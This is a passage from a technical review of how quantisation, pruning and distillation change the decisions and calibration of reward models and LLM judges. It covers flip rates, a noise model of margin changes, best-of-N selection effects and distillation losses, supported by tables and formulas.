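Software differences of this size could not produce the 0.6B reward model's 7% to 12% churn, but they could account for a noticeable part of the 1.1% to 1.6% churn at 8 billion parameters. Shewale and colleagues ran everything on one type of GPU, which removes some sources of variation, but their tables do not include a comparison of a BF16 model with itself at another batch size.

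Judges that reason in writing may be more sensitive, because one changed word affects everything that follows. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that, in BF16, the accuracy of generated answers varied with batch size and the number of GPUs, even without random sampling. Accuracy varied much less with 32-bit numbers.

### A noise model for flips

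Quantisation changes every margin a little, and a decision flips if the change is large enough to carry the margin past zero. Shewale and colleagues treat this change as random noise. If $m$ is the original margin and $\tilde m$ the margin after quantisation, then

$$\tilde m = m + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ follows a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. (Here $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and has nothing to do with the sigmoid function.)

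If $m$ is positive, the decision flips when $\varepsilon$ is below $-m$. Dividing by $\sigma$ turns this into a question about a standard bell curve, and the probability is $\Phi(-m/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. If $m$ is negative, the decision flips when $\varepsilon$ is above $|m|$, which is equally likely because the curve is symmetric. Both cases give

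$$P(\text{flip}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{|m|}{\sigma}\right).$$

$\sigma$ is the standard deviation of $\tilde m - m$ over a set of pairs that both versions have scored, so measuring it does not require counting flips. For the 1B Llama model, it was 0.87 under NF4 and 1.55 under INT4-RTN, measured on half of RewardBench.

A margin of 1.2 between two responses corresponds to 77% confidence for this model. Under NF4, the noise must be at least $1.2/0.87 = 1.38$ standard deviations below zero to flip the decision, which has a probability of about 8%. INT4-RTN adds more noise, so 0.77 standard deviations are enough and the probability is 22%. The table also includes a narrower and a wider margin.

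| Original margin | Original confidence | Flip probability, NF4 | Flip probability, INT4-RTN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 41% | 45% |
| 1.2 | 77% | 8% | 22% |
| 3.0 | 95% | 0.03% | 2.6% |

Shewale and colleagues call margins smaller than $2\sigma$ the vulnerability window. The formula gives a flip probability of 2.3% at the edge of this window. In each of the 30 reward-model settings, between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred inside the window, so the formula correctly identifies where flips are likely.

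### Where the formula is wrong

The formula predicted too many flips in all 30 settings. The researchers measured $\sigma$ on one half of RewardBench and predicted the churn on the other. For the 1B model under NF4, they predicted 7.3% churn and observed 3.8%. In the 16 NF4 and INT4-RTN settings, the predicted churn was between 1.3 and 2.5 times the observed churn. The researchers treat the prediction as a cautious upper estimate and don't explain why it is too high.

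One possible reason is that the noise includes more very large errors than a bell curve would. Suppose that 95% of the changes to the margin are +0.5 or −0.5 and the other 5% are +4 or −4, with each sign equally likely. The standard deviation is 1.02, mostly because of the rare large changes. For a margin of 1, the formula gives a flip probability of 16%, but only a change of −4 would flip the decision, which happens 2.5% of the time. For a margin of 3.5, the formula gives 0.03%, but the real probability is still 2.5%. Noise like this causes fewer flips than predicted at small margins and more at large ones. The measured noise did have more extreme values than a bell curve in every setting for which the paper reports its shape.

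Quantisation also shrinks margins, by about 41% on average for the 0.6B model on the mathematics comparisons under INT4-RTN. Like temperature scaling, shrinking alone lowers confidence without flipping any preferences. For a margin of 1.2, a 41% reduction lowers confidence from 77% to 67%. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite a rival account by Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in which roughly proportional shrinking predicts the flip rates of 16 models with a median error of one point. Shewale and colleagues gained little by adding shrinkage and a constant shift to the noise formula, which then predicted flips better in 17 of the 30 settings and worse in the other 13.

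Whether the smaller margins make a reward model better or worse calibrated depends on whether it was overconfident before quantisation. Shewale and colleagues use ECE only to evaluate their predictions of churn and do not report it for their reward models or judges.

The formula can also predict too few flips for judges. The judges in this test gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and their margins are averages over both orders of the answers.

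| Judge | Accuracy in BF16 | Quantiser | Margins within $2\sigma$ | Predicted churn | Observed churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | NF4 | 22% | 4.3% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.0% | INT4-RTN | 33% | 6.8% | 6.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | NF4 | 48% | 11.2% | 7.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 72.6% | INT4-RTN | 55% | 13.3% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | NF4 | 81% | 20.1% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 67.4% | INT4-RTN | 90% | 23.6% | 37.6% |

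The 3B judge reversed more than a third of its decisions under INT4-RTN, many more than the formula predicted. Judges reversed decisions with margins of three to five times $\sigma$, which would almost never happen if the noise were normally distributed. A large margin relative to $\sigma$ is therefore weaker evidence that a decision will survive quantisation for a judge than for a scalar reward model.

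Accuracy is again a poor measure of how many decisions changed. INT4-RTN flipped 6.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's decisions, but 96 of the flips were helpful and 94 were harmful, so its accuracy rose slightly.

### Why small models flip more

Small reward models have more noise relative to their margins. In the Qwen3-based Skywork models under NF4, $\sigma$ was 34% of the standard deviation of the margins at 0.6 billion parameters and 10% at 8 billion. $\sigma$ fell by about a third, while the margins were more than twice as spread out in the larger model, so most of the improvement came from the margins. The share of decisions inside the vulnerability window fell from 24.9% to 7.0%.

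Only this ratio of margin to noise matters, because doubling all of a reward model's scores doubles both. The model becomes more confident, but the same decisions flip. High confidence alone therefore does not prevent flips, and a fixed confidence threshold does not correspond to the same flip risk in every model. For example, a margin of 2 is 1.3 times $\sigma$ for the 0.6B model under NF4 and twice $\sigma$ for the 8B model.

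Other studies only partly support the trend with size. Dutta and colleagues also found that larger language models usually had fewer flips. But Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two decision models, and the larger was more stable in only one of the two 4-bit formats. On the full set of questions, the 27B model flipped 1,000 answers in Q4_K_M and the 9B model flipped 1,108. In NVFP4, the 27B model flipped 1,502 and the 9B model 1,426.

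### Flips on right and wrong decisions

Quantisation flips a larger share of wrong decisions than of right ones, but most flips are harmful because most of the original decisions were right. For the 0.6B model under INT4-RTN, 2,511 comparisons from RewardBench and the mathematics problems were inside the vulnerability window. The original model was right on 2,065 of them and wrong on 446. Quantisation flipped 332 of the right decisions (16.1%) and 137 of the wrong ones (30.7%).

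The reason is the base rate. A wrong decision was 1.9 times as likely to flip, but there were 4.6 times as many right decisions. Dividing 4.6 by 1.9 gives 2.4 harmful flips for each helpful one. If $a$ is the accuracy inside the window and $f$ is the share of decisions that flip,

$$\frac{\text{harmful flips}}{\text{helpful flips}} = \frac{a}{1-a}\times\frac{f_{\text{right}}}{f_{\text{wrong}}}.$$

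The balance depends on both factors, and it can go either way.

| Reward model and quantiser | Accuracy inside the window | Right decisions that flip | Wrong decisions that flip | Harmful : helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 82.2% | 16.1% | 30.7% | 332 : 137 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 75.0% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 86 : 77 |
| Qwen3-8B, NF4 | 73.0% | 7.8% | 16.5% | 27 : 21 |
| GRM Gemma2-2B, NF4 | 68.3% | 8.9% | 21.2% | 59 : 65 |

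Wrong decisions flip more often than right ones, mainly because their margins tend to be smaller. Dutta and colleagues had found the same pattern in language models. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of Llama-2-70B's first choice exceeded that of its second by an average of 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Quantising the model to 4 bits with bitsandbytes changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. With several options, a changed wrong answer can still be wrong, whereas a reward model that reverses a wrong decision between two answers is always right afterwards.

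The harm from churn depends partly on the quality of a judge's confidence. A judge has a high AUROC when its right decisions tend to have larger margins than its errors, and it then loses fewer right decisions for each error that quantisation corrects. If right and wrong decisions in the 0.6B example had flipped at the same overall rate of 18.7%, about 386 flips would have been harmful and 83 helpful.

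The harmful share of the flips equals the original model's accuracy on the decisions that flipped. On RewardBench, this was 50% for the 1B model under NF4, so the original did no better than guessing on those decisions. It was 70% for the 0.6B model under INT4-RTN, so most of the decisions that quantisation overturned had been correct.

If the original model is calibrated, flipping a decision it made with confidence $c$ is harmful with probability $c$ and helpful with probability $1-c$, so the expected net loss is $2c-1$ correct decisions. That is 0.10 at 55% confidence and 0.90 at 95%. Nine flips at 55% confidence therefore reduce expected accuracy as much as one flip at 95%, so flips among confident decisions are worth examining separately.

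Base rates and margins only partly explain the flips. Noise that is independent of correctness would flip right and wrong decisions equally often at the same margin. For the 1B model under NF4, the formula predicted 86 harmful and 42 helpful flips on half of the comparisons, but there were 41 and 49. Across the 30 settings, it predicted 1.1 to 2.4 times as many harmful flips as occurred, while its predictions of helpful flips were within 20% in 19 settings. Right decisions were apparently more stable than expected from their margins, and the paper gives no explanation.

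### What best-of-N selection returns

Shewale and colleagues tested the effect of churn in use by using original and quantised reward models to choose from the same 64 candidate answers to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Half the problems came from MATH-500 and half from GSM8K, which has easier school problems. The last column gives the original's accuracy minus the quantised version's, with a 95% confidence interval.

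| Reward model and quantiser | Different candidate | Different candidate, no ties | Different final answer | Accuracy difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, NF4 | 50.3% | 34.5% | 4.5% | 0.8 (−0.1 to 1.7) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GPTQ | 61.4% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.7 (−0.5 to 1.9) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NF4 | 66.2% | 47.7% | 7.1% | 0.9 (−0.3 to 2.2) |
| Qwen3-0.6B, INT4-RTN | 82.1% | 65.7% | 9.6% | 1.2 (−0.4 to 2.8) |
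| GRM Gemma2-2B, NF4 | 21.1% | 14.6% | 2.6% | −0.1 (−0.8 to 0.7) |
| GRM Gemma2-2B, INT4-RTN | 28.9% | 22.1% | 4.2% | 0.4 (−0.5 to 1.4) |

Quantising the 1B model to NF4 hardly changed its accuracy on RewardBench, but it changed which candidate was selected for half of the problems. Some of these changes mean little, because BF16 scores are coarse. The 64 candidates for a problem had only 32 to 39 distinct scores, and on 12% to 15% of problems the highest score was tied, so the software took the tied candidate that came first in the list. The third column leaves out changes where either version had a tie for first place, and the selection still changed on more than a third of the problems.

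This many changes can occur alongside a RewardBench churn of 4% because the best few of 64 candidates may be almost equally good, and a small amount of noise can then reorder them. RewardBench pairs a good answer with a worse one, which leaves a wider margin.

Most of the new choices contained the same final answer in different words (90.7% of them for the 1B model under NF4). The final answer changed more often on MATH-500 (7.2% of problems) than on GSM8K (1.8%). These results may not carry over to essays, advice or other text without a single final answer, where candidates can differ in ways this test does not detect.

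The effect on accuracy is unclear. All six intervals in the table include zero, but the original scored higher in five of the six comparisons. The researchers also tested selections from 8, 16 and 32 candidates. Four of the 24 intervals in total excluded zero, and in those four the original scored higher by at most about one point. Three of the four came from the same model and quantiser. One point is ten problems out of 1,000, so it would take a larger test to show that the quantised models select equally well.

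Across the six settings, benchmark churn predicted the number of changed selections slightly better (rank correlation 0.89) than the loss of benchmark accuracy did (0.77). Six settings are too few to establish that churn is the better predictor in general.

When the wrong answers were written to be persuasive, the effect of NF4 depended on the family of reward models. The Skywork models below 8 billion parameters preferred the wrong answer more often after quantisation, with 73 harmful and 35 helpful flips, while the GRM models preferred it less often, with 13 harmful and 41 helpful flips.

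### Measuring churn before deployment

An operator can estimate churn by running both versions on a few hundred typical comparisons and counting the flips. This doesn't require labels, but finding out whether the flips are harmful does. Shewale and colleagues tested how well such an estimate predicts churn on other comparisons from the same dataset. With 200 RewardBench pairs, simple counting was off by 0.99 percentage points on average, and the noise formula by 2.35. With 500 pairs, the errors were 0.73 and 2.29. More data barely helped the formula because it still tended to predict too many flips.

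On the persuasive mathematics answers, the formula did better with 200 problems (0.21 points against 0.47) and about equally well with 500. Its advantage was larger when the researchers used one dataset to predict churn on the other.

| Prediction | Noise formula | Counted churn | Logistic regression on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| From RewardBench to the mathematics answers | 0.59 | 3.40 | 0.33 |
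| From the mathematics answers to RewardBench | 1.10 | 3.40 | 1.55 |

The numbers are average errors in percentage points. The noise formula and the regression use the margins on the new data, so they can adapt to it, whereas a counted churn rate cannot. The regression is fitted to observed flips and estimates how the flip probability falls as the margin grows. It did about as well overall as the noise formula, so the formula's bell curve is not essential. The advantage of both methods over a counted rate has limited practical use, because they need the original model's margins on the new data. An operator who has computed those can run the quantised model, which takes less compute to run, on the same data and count the flips.

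Margins remain useful for finding the decisions that are likely to flip. Within one model and quantiser, ranking the RewardBench comparisons by the size of the original margin separated flipped decisions from stable ones with an AUROC of 0.927. The formula gives the same ranking, because dividing every margin by the same $\sigma$ does not change their order.

An operator can also have the original model rescore the doubtful candidates. Shewale and colleagues tested this on the 0.6B model under INT4-RTN, with 32 candidates per problem. Quantisation had lowered accuracy by 0.99 points, and rescoring in BF16 the 25% of candidates closest to the top score recovered 0.79 points. When an 8B model did the rescoring, the simpler rule of rescoring a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates per problem did 0.35 points better than the margin threshold for the same compute.

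## Confidence on right and wrong answers after quantisation and pruning

No published study appears to compare the ECE of a judge or guard model before and after quantisation. *The Vulnerability Window* covers three quantised judges but counts flips instead of measuring calibration. The closest evidence comes from language models answering questions, so it applies to judges only by inference. Some of these tests resemble judging, because the model picks one of a few fixed options and its confidence is the probability of that option.

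### Confidence after GPTQ and NF4

Yang and colleagues tested eight language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on nine benchmarks, before and after 4-bit quantisation. The first group of benchmarks tests school science, common misconceptions and, in SQuAD2, whether the model can tell if a passage contains the answer to a question. The second group has six tests of knowledge and common sense. The GPTQ results in the table are from runs that used random questions and answers as sample data.

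| | Accuracy | Doubt when correct | Confidence on errors | Signed gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group, original | 64.8% | 16.4% | 72.3% | +14.8 |
| First group, GPTQ | 63.2% | 19.1% | 70.4% | +13.9 |
| First group, NF4 | 62.4% | 16.5% | 72.3% | +16.9 |
| Second group, original | 72.3% | 15.8% | 70.7% | +8.2 |
| Second group, GPTQ | 68.8% | 19.4% | 68.2% | +7.9 |
| Second group, NF4 | 69.5% | 16.5% | 71.0% | +10.2 |

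The last column is calculated from the other three using the formula for the split by correctness. It is approximate because the published values are averages over models and benchmarks.

Quantising with NF4 lowered accuracy but left confidence almost unchanged on both right and wrong answers, so the models became about two points more overconfident. GPTQ lowered confidence on both right and wrong answers, roughly in step with accuracy, so the signed gap barely changed. In the second group, both quantisers reduced the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers from 13.5 points to 12.5. Yang and colleagues describe this small drop as a loss of separation between reliable and unreliable answers.

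The lower confidence on errors under GPTQ is not necessarily an improvement, because new errors on close questions also pull the average down.

ECE changed little on average. With GPTQ it fell by 0.3 points in the first group and rose by 0.2 in the second, and with NF4 it rose by 1.2 and 1.5 points. Across the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, NF4 worsened ECE in 48 and GPTQ in 44. The Brier score got worse more often, in 59 combinations with NF4 and 62 with GPTQ. Since the Brier score also worsens when confidence is less informative about which answers are right, much of the damage probably came from that loss of information.

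These averages hide large changes on individual questions. Under NF4, average confidence shifted by only 1.9 points, but the gap in probability between the two leading options changed by about 14 points on a typical question. An operator who escalates close cases would therefore escalate a different set of questions after quantisation.

Yang and colleagues then fitted a separate temperature for each quantised model and benchmark. This brought ECE 9 to 10 points below the original models' in the first group and about 5 points below in the second. The comparison favours the quantised models, because the originals were not corrected in this way. It still suggests that the original models' overconfidence was a bigger problem than anything quantisation added.

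For AWQ, the paper reports the ECE of the quantised models but not of the originals, so the results do not show whether AWQ improved or worsened calibration. In the first group, ECE ranged from 18.7% to 21.1% depending on the sample data.

Earlier studies mostly found lower confidence after quantisation. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered confidence in the correct answer and raised calibration error, with the largest effects on questions where the original model was already unsure, according to a summary in *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026). *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found slightly lower confidence in most 4-bit models. The largest drop it highlights was 13%, for Llama-2-7B on a toxicity dataset, which is the test closest to a guard model's work.

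### Choosing the quantiser's sample data

GPTQ tries to reproduce the original model's behaviour on its sample data, so different texts produce different quantised models. Yang and colleagues' method, Doubt-Preserving Quantization (DPQ), includes questions on which the original model was undecided. It gives each candidate question a doubt score

$$b = 1 - (p_1 - p_2),$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities of the two leading options. A question with probabilities of 51% and 49% scores 0.98, and one with 95% and 5% scores 0.10.

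The candidates are 1,024 training questions, half from the science test ARC-Challenge and half from SQuAD2. In the version that worked best on SQuAD2, the sample data consists of the 96 questions with the highest doubt, each joined to the original model's top option or options, plus 32 generic texts. The generic texts keep the quantiser from fitting only unusual cases. GPTQ then runs as usual, and using the finished model takes no more resources than using any other GPTQ model.

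On SQuAD2, quantised models made the same decision as their originals on 74.5% of questions when GPTQ used Wikipedia text as sample data, 82.7% when it used random questions and answers, and 85.0% with DPQ. Most of the gain therefore came from replacing Wikipedia text with questions and answers, and DPQ's selection of doubtful questions added about two points.

Llama-3.2-1B accounts for much of the remaining disagreement. Without it, the average agreement for DPQ rises from 85.0% to 93.6%. The two averages imply that quantisation reversed about 76% of Llama-3.2-1B's yes-or-no decisions.

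The best proportion of doubtful questions is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues argue that the sample data should contain about the same share of them as the task the model will face. Agreement was 85% when doubtful questions made up three quarters of the sample data, and about 81% when they made up none, a quarter, half or all of it. If the argument is right, agreement should improve gradually as the share approaches the best value, so the single higher result may be partly luck.

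The version that did best on SQuAD2 did worse on the six benchmarks of the second group, where its agreement was 81.8%, compared with 83.6% for random questions from similar tasks. NF4, which uses no sample data, reached 86.4%.

DPQ is designed to preserve the original model's behaviour, including any overconfidence, and it did not improve calibration. Its average ECE was higher than the original models' by 0.2 points in the first group and 0.4 points in the second. Preserving behaviour can even conflict with improving calibration. When Yang and colleagues used the same sample data with AWQ on SQuAD2, DPQ gave slightly higher agreement than Wikipedia text (85.5% against 84.8%) but a higher ECE (25.0% against 21.2%).

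An operator could try the same idea on a judge by giving the quantiser comparisons that the original judge scored as nearly tied. That might preserve more of the judge's decisions, but an overconfident judge would still need its confidence corrected.

### Confidence in answers lost to compression

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, looked only at questions that a model answered correctly before compression and incorrectly afterwards. They compressed three language models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using several forms of quantisation and pruning. Their main test, PopQA, has about 14,000 factual questions, which the models answer by writing freely instead of choosing from options.

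The table shows three mild forms of compression applied to Llama-3.1-8B. WANDA sets individual weights to zero if they are small or multiply small values. ShortGPT removes the layers that change their input least. The last three columns give the median confidence in the new wrong answers, with questions grouped by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page.

| Compression | Right answers lost | Rare subjects | Middle | Popular subjects |
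|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 22.3% | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| WANDA, 30% of weights removed | 22.6% | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| ShortGPT, 5% of layers removed | 35.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The original model answered only 26% of questions correctly, so the loss under GPTQ is about 6% of all questions. The losses exclude wrong answers that became right, which would offset part of the fall in accuracy.

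Wu and colleagues calculate these confidence values from the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, an answer with two tokens of probability 0.9 and 0.4 gets $\sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.6$. For each compressed model, they fit an isotonic regression on 20% of the questions to convert this raw score into the share of correct answers at that score, and they report results on the other 80%. A confidence of 0.5 therefore means that about half of the answers with a similar raw score were correct, not that the model itself gave the answer a probability of 0.5.

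Confidence values near 0.5 on wrong answers do not show overconfidence, as Wu and colleagues call the result. Suppose a compressed model gives 1,000 answers with a recalibrated confidence of 0.5, and 500 of them are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, yet the 500 wrong answers all have a confidence of 0.5.

The values show that confidence is a poor way to find the lost answers. After recalibration, the average confidence over all questions should be close to the model's accuracy, which is about a quarter or less. The average confidence on the lost answers is roughly twice that, so an operator who reviews only the least confident answers would miss most of them.

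The regression also hides some of the effect of compression. If all of a compressed model's raw probabilities were too high, a regression fitted on that model would lower them, and the published values would not show the error. An operator who kept using a correction fitted on the original model would still get probabilities that were too high.

ECE can then be misleading, because a model that is right 1% of the time with 1% confidence has an ECE of zero. After recalibration, ECE was lower than the original model's in 100 of 105 combinations of model and compression setting on PopQA, and some of the largest improvements came from models that had stopped working. With 2-bit GPTQ, Llama lost 97.3% of its correct answers and was right on about 1% of questions, while its median confidence in the lost answers on rare and popular subjects was close to 0.03.

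At least one published value is hard to reconcile with successful recalibration. When OmniQuant, another quantiser, compressed Llama to 2 bits, the model got less than 2% of questions right, but its median confidence in lost answers stayed around 0.4. Lost answers made up at least 24% of all questions, so the half with a confidence of about 0.4 or more would alone bring the average confidence over all questions to nearly 5%, well above the accuracy.

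The higher confidence on popular subjects is not a general pattern either. Across all models and settings on PopQA, median confidence in lost answers was higher for popular subjects than for rare ones in only 55 of 105 cases.

The pruning results may overstate the harm to a production judge, because Wu and colleagues did not retrain the pruned models. Removing 25% of the layers with ShortGPT made Llama-3.1-8B almost useless. Fedorov and colleagues removed the same share of layers from their small guard model, but then trained it to match a larger one.

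### Pruning and quantisation in image classifiers

In an earlier study of image classifiers, *Uncovering the Hidden Cost of Model Compression*, Misra, Chaudhary and colleagues (2023) found opposite effects for pruning and quantisation. They adapted compressed classifiers to new tasks by visual prompting, which adds a learned pattern to every image and leaves the classifier's weights unchanged.

All three pruning methods raised the classifiers' ECE on all eight datasets. As precision fell from 32 bits to 2, the quantised classifiers' ECE stayed the same or decreased.

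Misra and colleagues looked at right and wrong predictions separately to explain the difference. As quantisation lowered accuracy, the classifiers became less confident in their correct predictions and spread their probabilities more evenly when they were wrong. In pruned classifiers, confidence in correct predictions went up and down without a clear trend, and probabilities on wrong predictions were at least as concentrated as in the original classifiers.

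The comparison does not isolate the effect of the compression method, because the pruned classifiers in the calibration tests were ResNet-50 models, an older design, and the quantised ones were vision transformers. The quantisation method also included training the models to work at low precision, and on their original task the 4-bit versions were more accurate than the 32-bit ones. Simply rounding a judge's weights to 4 bits involves no such training.

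### What noise does to a calibrated reward model

We can derive the same two tendencies, falling accuracy and falling confidence, for a reward model from how quantisation changes its margins. This result is calculated under assumptions rather than measured.

Suppose the original reward model is perfectly calibrated, so that answer A is better with probability $\operatorname{sigmoid}(m_0)$ when the margin is $m_0$. Suppose also that its margins follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and that quantisation adds the independent noise of the flip model, with standard deviation $\sigma$. An operator sees only the quantised margin $m$, which is $m_0$ plus this noise.

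The first step is to estimate the original margin from the quantised one. Very large original margins are rarer than moderate ones, so a large quantised margin has probably had some help from the noise. For bell curves, the original margin given $m$ is again a bell curve, with mean $km$ and variance $v$, where

$$k = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}, \qquad v = k\sigma^2.$$

The second step averages the probability of being right over all the original margins that are still possible. This lowers it further, because the sigmoid flattens towards the top. An original margin of 2 means 88% confidence, but if the margin is equally likely to be 1 or 3, the average of 73% and 95% is only 84%. A standard approximation for the average gives

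$$\text{justified log-odds} \approx \frac{k\,m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}.$$

The justified log-odds are the margin that would correspond to the true probability. With $\sigma = 1.31$ and $\tau = 3.85$, the noise is 34% of the spread of the margins, the same ratio that *The Vulnerability Window* reports for the 0.6-billion-parameter Skywork model under NF4. Then $k$ is 0.90, $v$ is 1.54 and the justified log-odds are 0.71 times the quantised margin. A stated confidence of 95% corresponds to a margin of 2.94. The justified log-odds are then 2.08, a confidence of about 89%, so decisions at that level would be wrong 11% of the time instead of 5%. For a stated confidence of 80%, the justified confidence would be about 73%.

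The formula multiplies every margin by the same number, so temperature scaling can correct this. Here a temperature of $1/0.71$, or about 1.41, restores calibration, but it doesn't reverse the decisions that the noise has flipped.

A larger reward model gains less in calibration than in stability, because the number of flips depends only on the ratio of noise to spread, while calibration also depends on the absolute size of the noise. With noise $\sigma = 1$ and spread $\tau = 10$, there would be far fewer flips, but a stated confidence of 95% should still be only about 92%.

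### When margins shrink

Shrinking the margins has the opposite effect on confidence. If quantisation multiplied every margin of a calibrated model by 0.66 and added no noise, the model would become underconfident. A confidence of 95% after quantisation would correspond to an original margin of $2.94/0.66 = 4.46$, which means about 99% accuracy.

The measured $\sigma$ is not enough to distinguish the two cases, because it is the standard deviation of all changes to the margin, including systematic ones. If the original margins have a standard deviation of 3.85, shrinking them by 34% produces changes with a standard deviation of 1.31, the same as in the noise example. When the stated confidence is 95%, the justified confidence could therefore be from about 89% to about 99%, depending on the cause.

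Compression probably adds noise to the margins and shrinks them at the same time. If the noisy margins shrink by 29%, the two effects on confidence cancel and the model stays calibrated, although it still makes more errors. *The Vulnerability Window* reports an average shrinkage of 41% for one setting, which with the same noise would leave the model slightly underconfident.

Comparing the spread of the margins before and after quantisation indicates, without labels, whether noise or shrinkage has the stronger effect. In the example, noise alone would widen the spread from 3.85 to 4.07, while shrinkage alone would narrow it to 2.54.

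The language models studied by Yang and colleagues show similar patterns. Under NF4, accuracy fell but confidence stayed almost the same, as expected from noise with little shrinkage. Under GPTQ, both fell, as expected from noise and shrinkage combined. This is only a resemblance, because those models were already overconfident before quantisation and often chose among more than two options.

The calculation is least reliable for judges. Large changes in their margins were more common than under a normal distribution, so confident decisions could lose more accuracy than calculated. For reward models, the calculation may overestimate the loss, because right decisions survived quantisation more often than expected from their margins. This suggests that the noise is related to correctness, although the calculation treats the two as independent.

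An operator can avoid these assumptions by fitting the correction or the confidence threshold on the quantised model's own scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested this with three language models that declined to answer when their confidence was too low. The study set each threshold on labelled examples scored at the precision in use, aiming for an error rate of at most 10%. The error rate stayed below that limit at 16, 8 and 4 bits, but quantisation had a larger effect on the share of questions the models answered.

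## Distilled judges and reward models

Distillation trains a new, usually smaller judge on a teacher's outputs, whereas quantisation and pruning alter an existing judge. The outputs can be verdicts alone, probabilities or written reasoning. The student's confidence depends on how much of the teacher's uncertainty these outputs contain.

### Training on verdicts

Suppose a calibrated teacher model gives answer A a 60% probability of being better, so A is better in 60% of such comparisons. If the developer keeps only the teacher's most probable verdict, the student is trained on the label "A" every time. Its training loss is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives A. The loss is 0.51 at 60% and 0.01 at 99%, and it keeps falling as $p$ approaches 100%. After many similar comparisons, the student's probability for A is close to 100%. Its verdicts match the teacher's, but it is overconfident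 by nearly 40 percentage points.

Keeping only the teacher's most probable verdict removes its uncertainty from the labels. If the developer instead draws each verdict at random according to the teacher's probabilities, 1,000 comparisons where the teacher gives A a 60% probability get about 600 labels for A and 400 for B, and the student's average penalty is lowest when it predicts 60% for A. Filtering can remove the uncertainty again. If people choose B in 40% of these comparisons and the developer keeps only those where the human label matches the teacher's "A", every remaining label is "A".

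The student regains some uncertainty if it cannot distinguish comparisons the teacher labels A from others the teacher labels B. But its confidence then reflects how well it can predict the teacher's verdict, which can differ from how often that verdict is right.

### Training on probabilities and reasoning

If the student receives the teacher's probability $q$ for A, the usual penalty is

$$-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p),$$

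which is lowest at $p=q$. With $q=0.6$, it is 0.67 at 60% and 1.85 at 99%, so the student has no reason to become certain. It also learns the teacher's miscalibration. If the teacher gives A 90% where A is better only 60% of the time, the student learns 90%.

A calibrated teacher can produce a calibrated student even if the student is much weaker. Suppose the teacher gives response A a 95% probability of being better in half of the comparisons and 15% in the other half, and the student cannot tell the halves apart. The student minimizes its penalty by predicting the average, 55%. Because the teacher is calibrated, A is better in 55% of the comparisons.

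This no longer works if the student copies the teacher's confidence in whichever verdict the teacher chose. If the teacher is 95% confident in A in half the cases and 85% confident in B in the other half, a student that always chooses A and reports the average confidence, 90%, is right only 55% of the time.

A student model trained on a teacher model's written reasoning can pick up the teacher's certainty, because the reasoning contains the teacher's stated percentages and assured tone. Developers also often keep only the reasoning that led to a correct answer, so the student gets few examples of reasoning that ends in doubt.

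### What RM-Distiller takes from the teacher

Reward models distilled from language models usually learn only from the teacher's verdicts. In *RM-Distiller*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to use more information from the teacher. Their student was a 3-billion-parameter reward model based on Qwen2.5, trained on 10,000 prompts with either GPT-4o or Qwen3-14B as the teacher.

The teacher first improves the worse answer in a pair, changing as little as possible. In one example, a wrong answer claims that `L[0]` gives the last element of a Python list, and the rewritten version uses `L[-1]`. The two versions differ only in what makes one better, so the student cannot rely on length or style to tell them apart.

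The teacher also grades answers from 1 to 10, and the student's margin has to match the difference between the grades. With $r$ for the student's scores and $s$ for the teacher's grades, the loss is

$$L_{\text{margin}}=\bigl((r_{\text{better}}-r_{\text{worse}})-(s_{\text{better}}-s_{\text{worse}})\bigr)^2.$$

Finally, the student learns to predict the teacher's own answer to each prompt, so that it keeps its general command of language. The loss for this, averaged over the tokens of the answer, is

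$$L_{\text{reg}}=-\alpha\log P_{\text{student}}(\text{token})+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}),$$

where KL measures how far the student's probabilities for the next token are from the teacher's. The total loss is $(1-\alpha-\beta)L_{\text{margin}}+L_{\text{reg}}$. Both weights were 0.2 with Qwen3-14B, while $\beta$ was zero with GPT-4o, which does not reveal the necessary probabilities. The probabilities that the student does receive concern the next word of an answer and not which answer is better.

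The table shows accuracy as Zhou and colleagues added each part.

| Training | GPT-4o teacher: RewardBench | GPT-4o teacher: RM-Bench | Qwen3-14B teacher: RewardBench | Qwen3-14B teacher: RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts only | 70.3% | 55.9% | 71.8% | 56.7% |
| Grade differences | 72.7% | 57.3% | 75.7% | 59.5% |
| With rewritten answers | 76.8% | 58.8% | 78.7% | 61.5% |
| With the teacher's own answers | 79.5% | 61.1% | 80.2% | 62.7% |

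The teachers reached 82.4% and 83.9% on RewardBench. With GPT-4o as the teacher, the full method raised accuracy on the hard part of RM-Bench from 13.6% to 32.2%, still well below random guessing. Language models trained by reinforcement learning with the distilled model scored 1.9 to 2.7 points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chat benchmark, than those trained with the verdict-only reward model.

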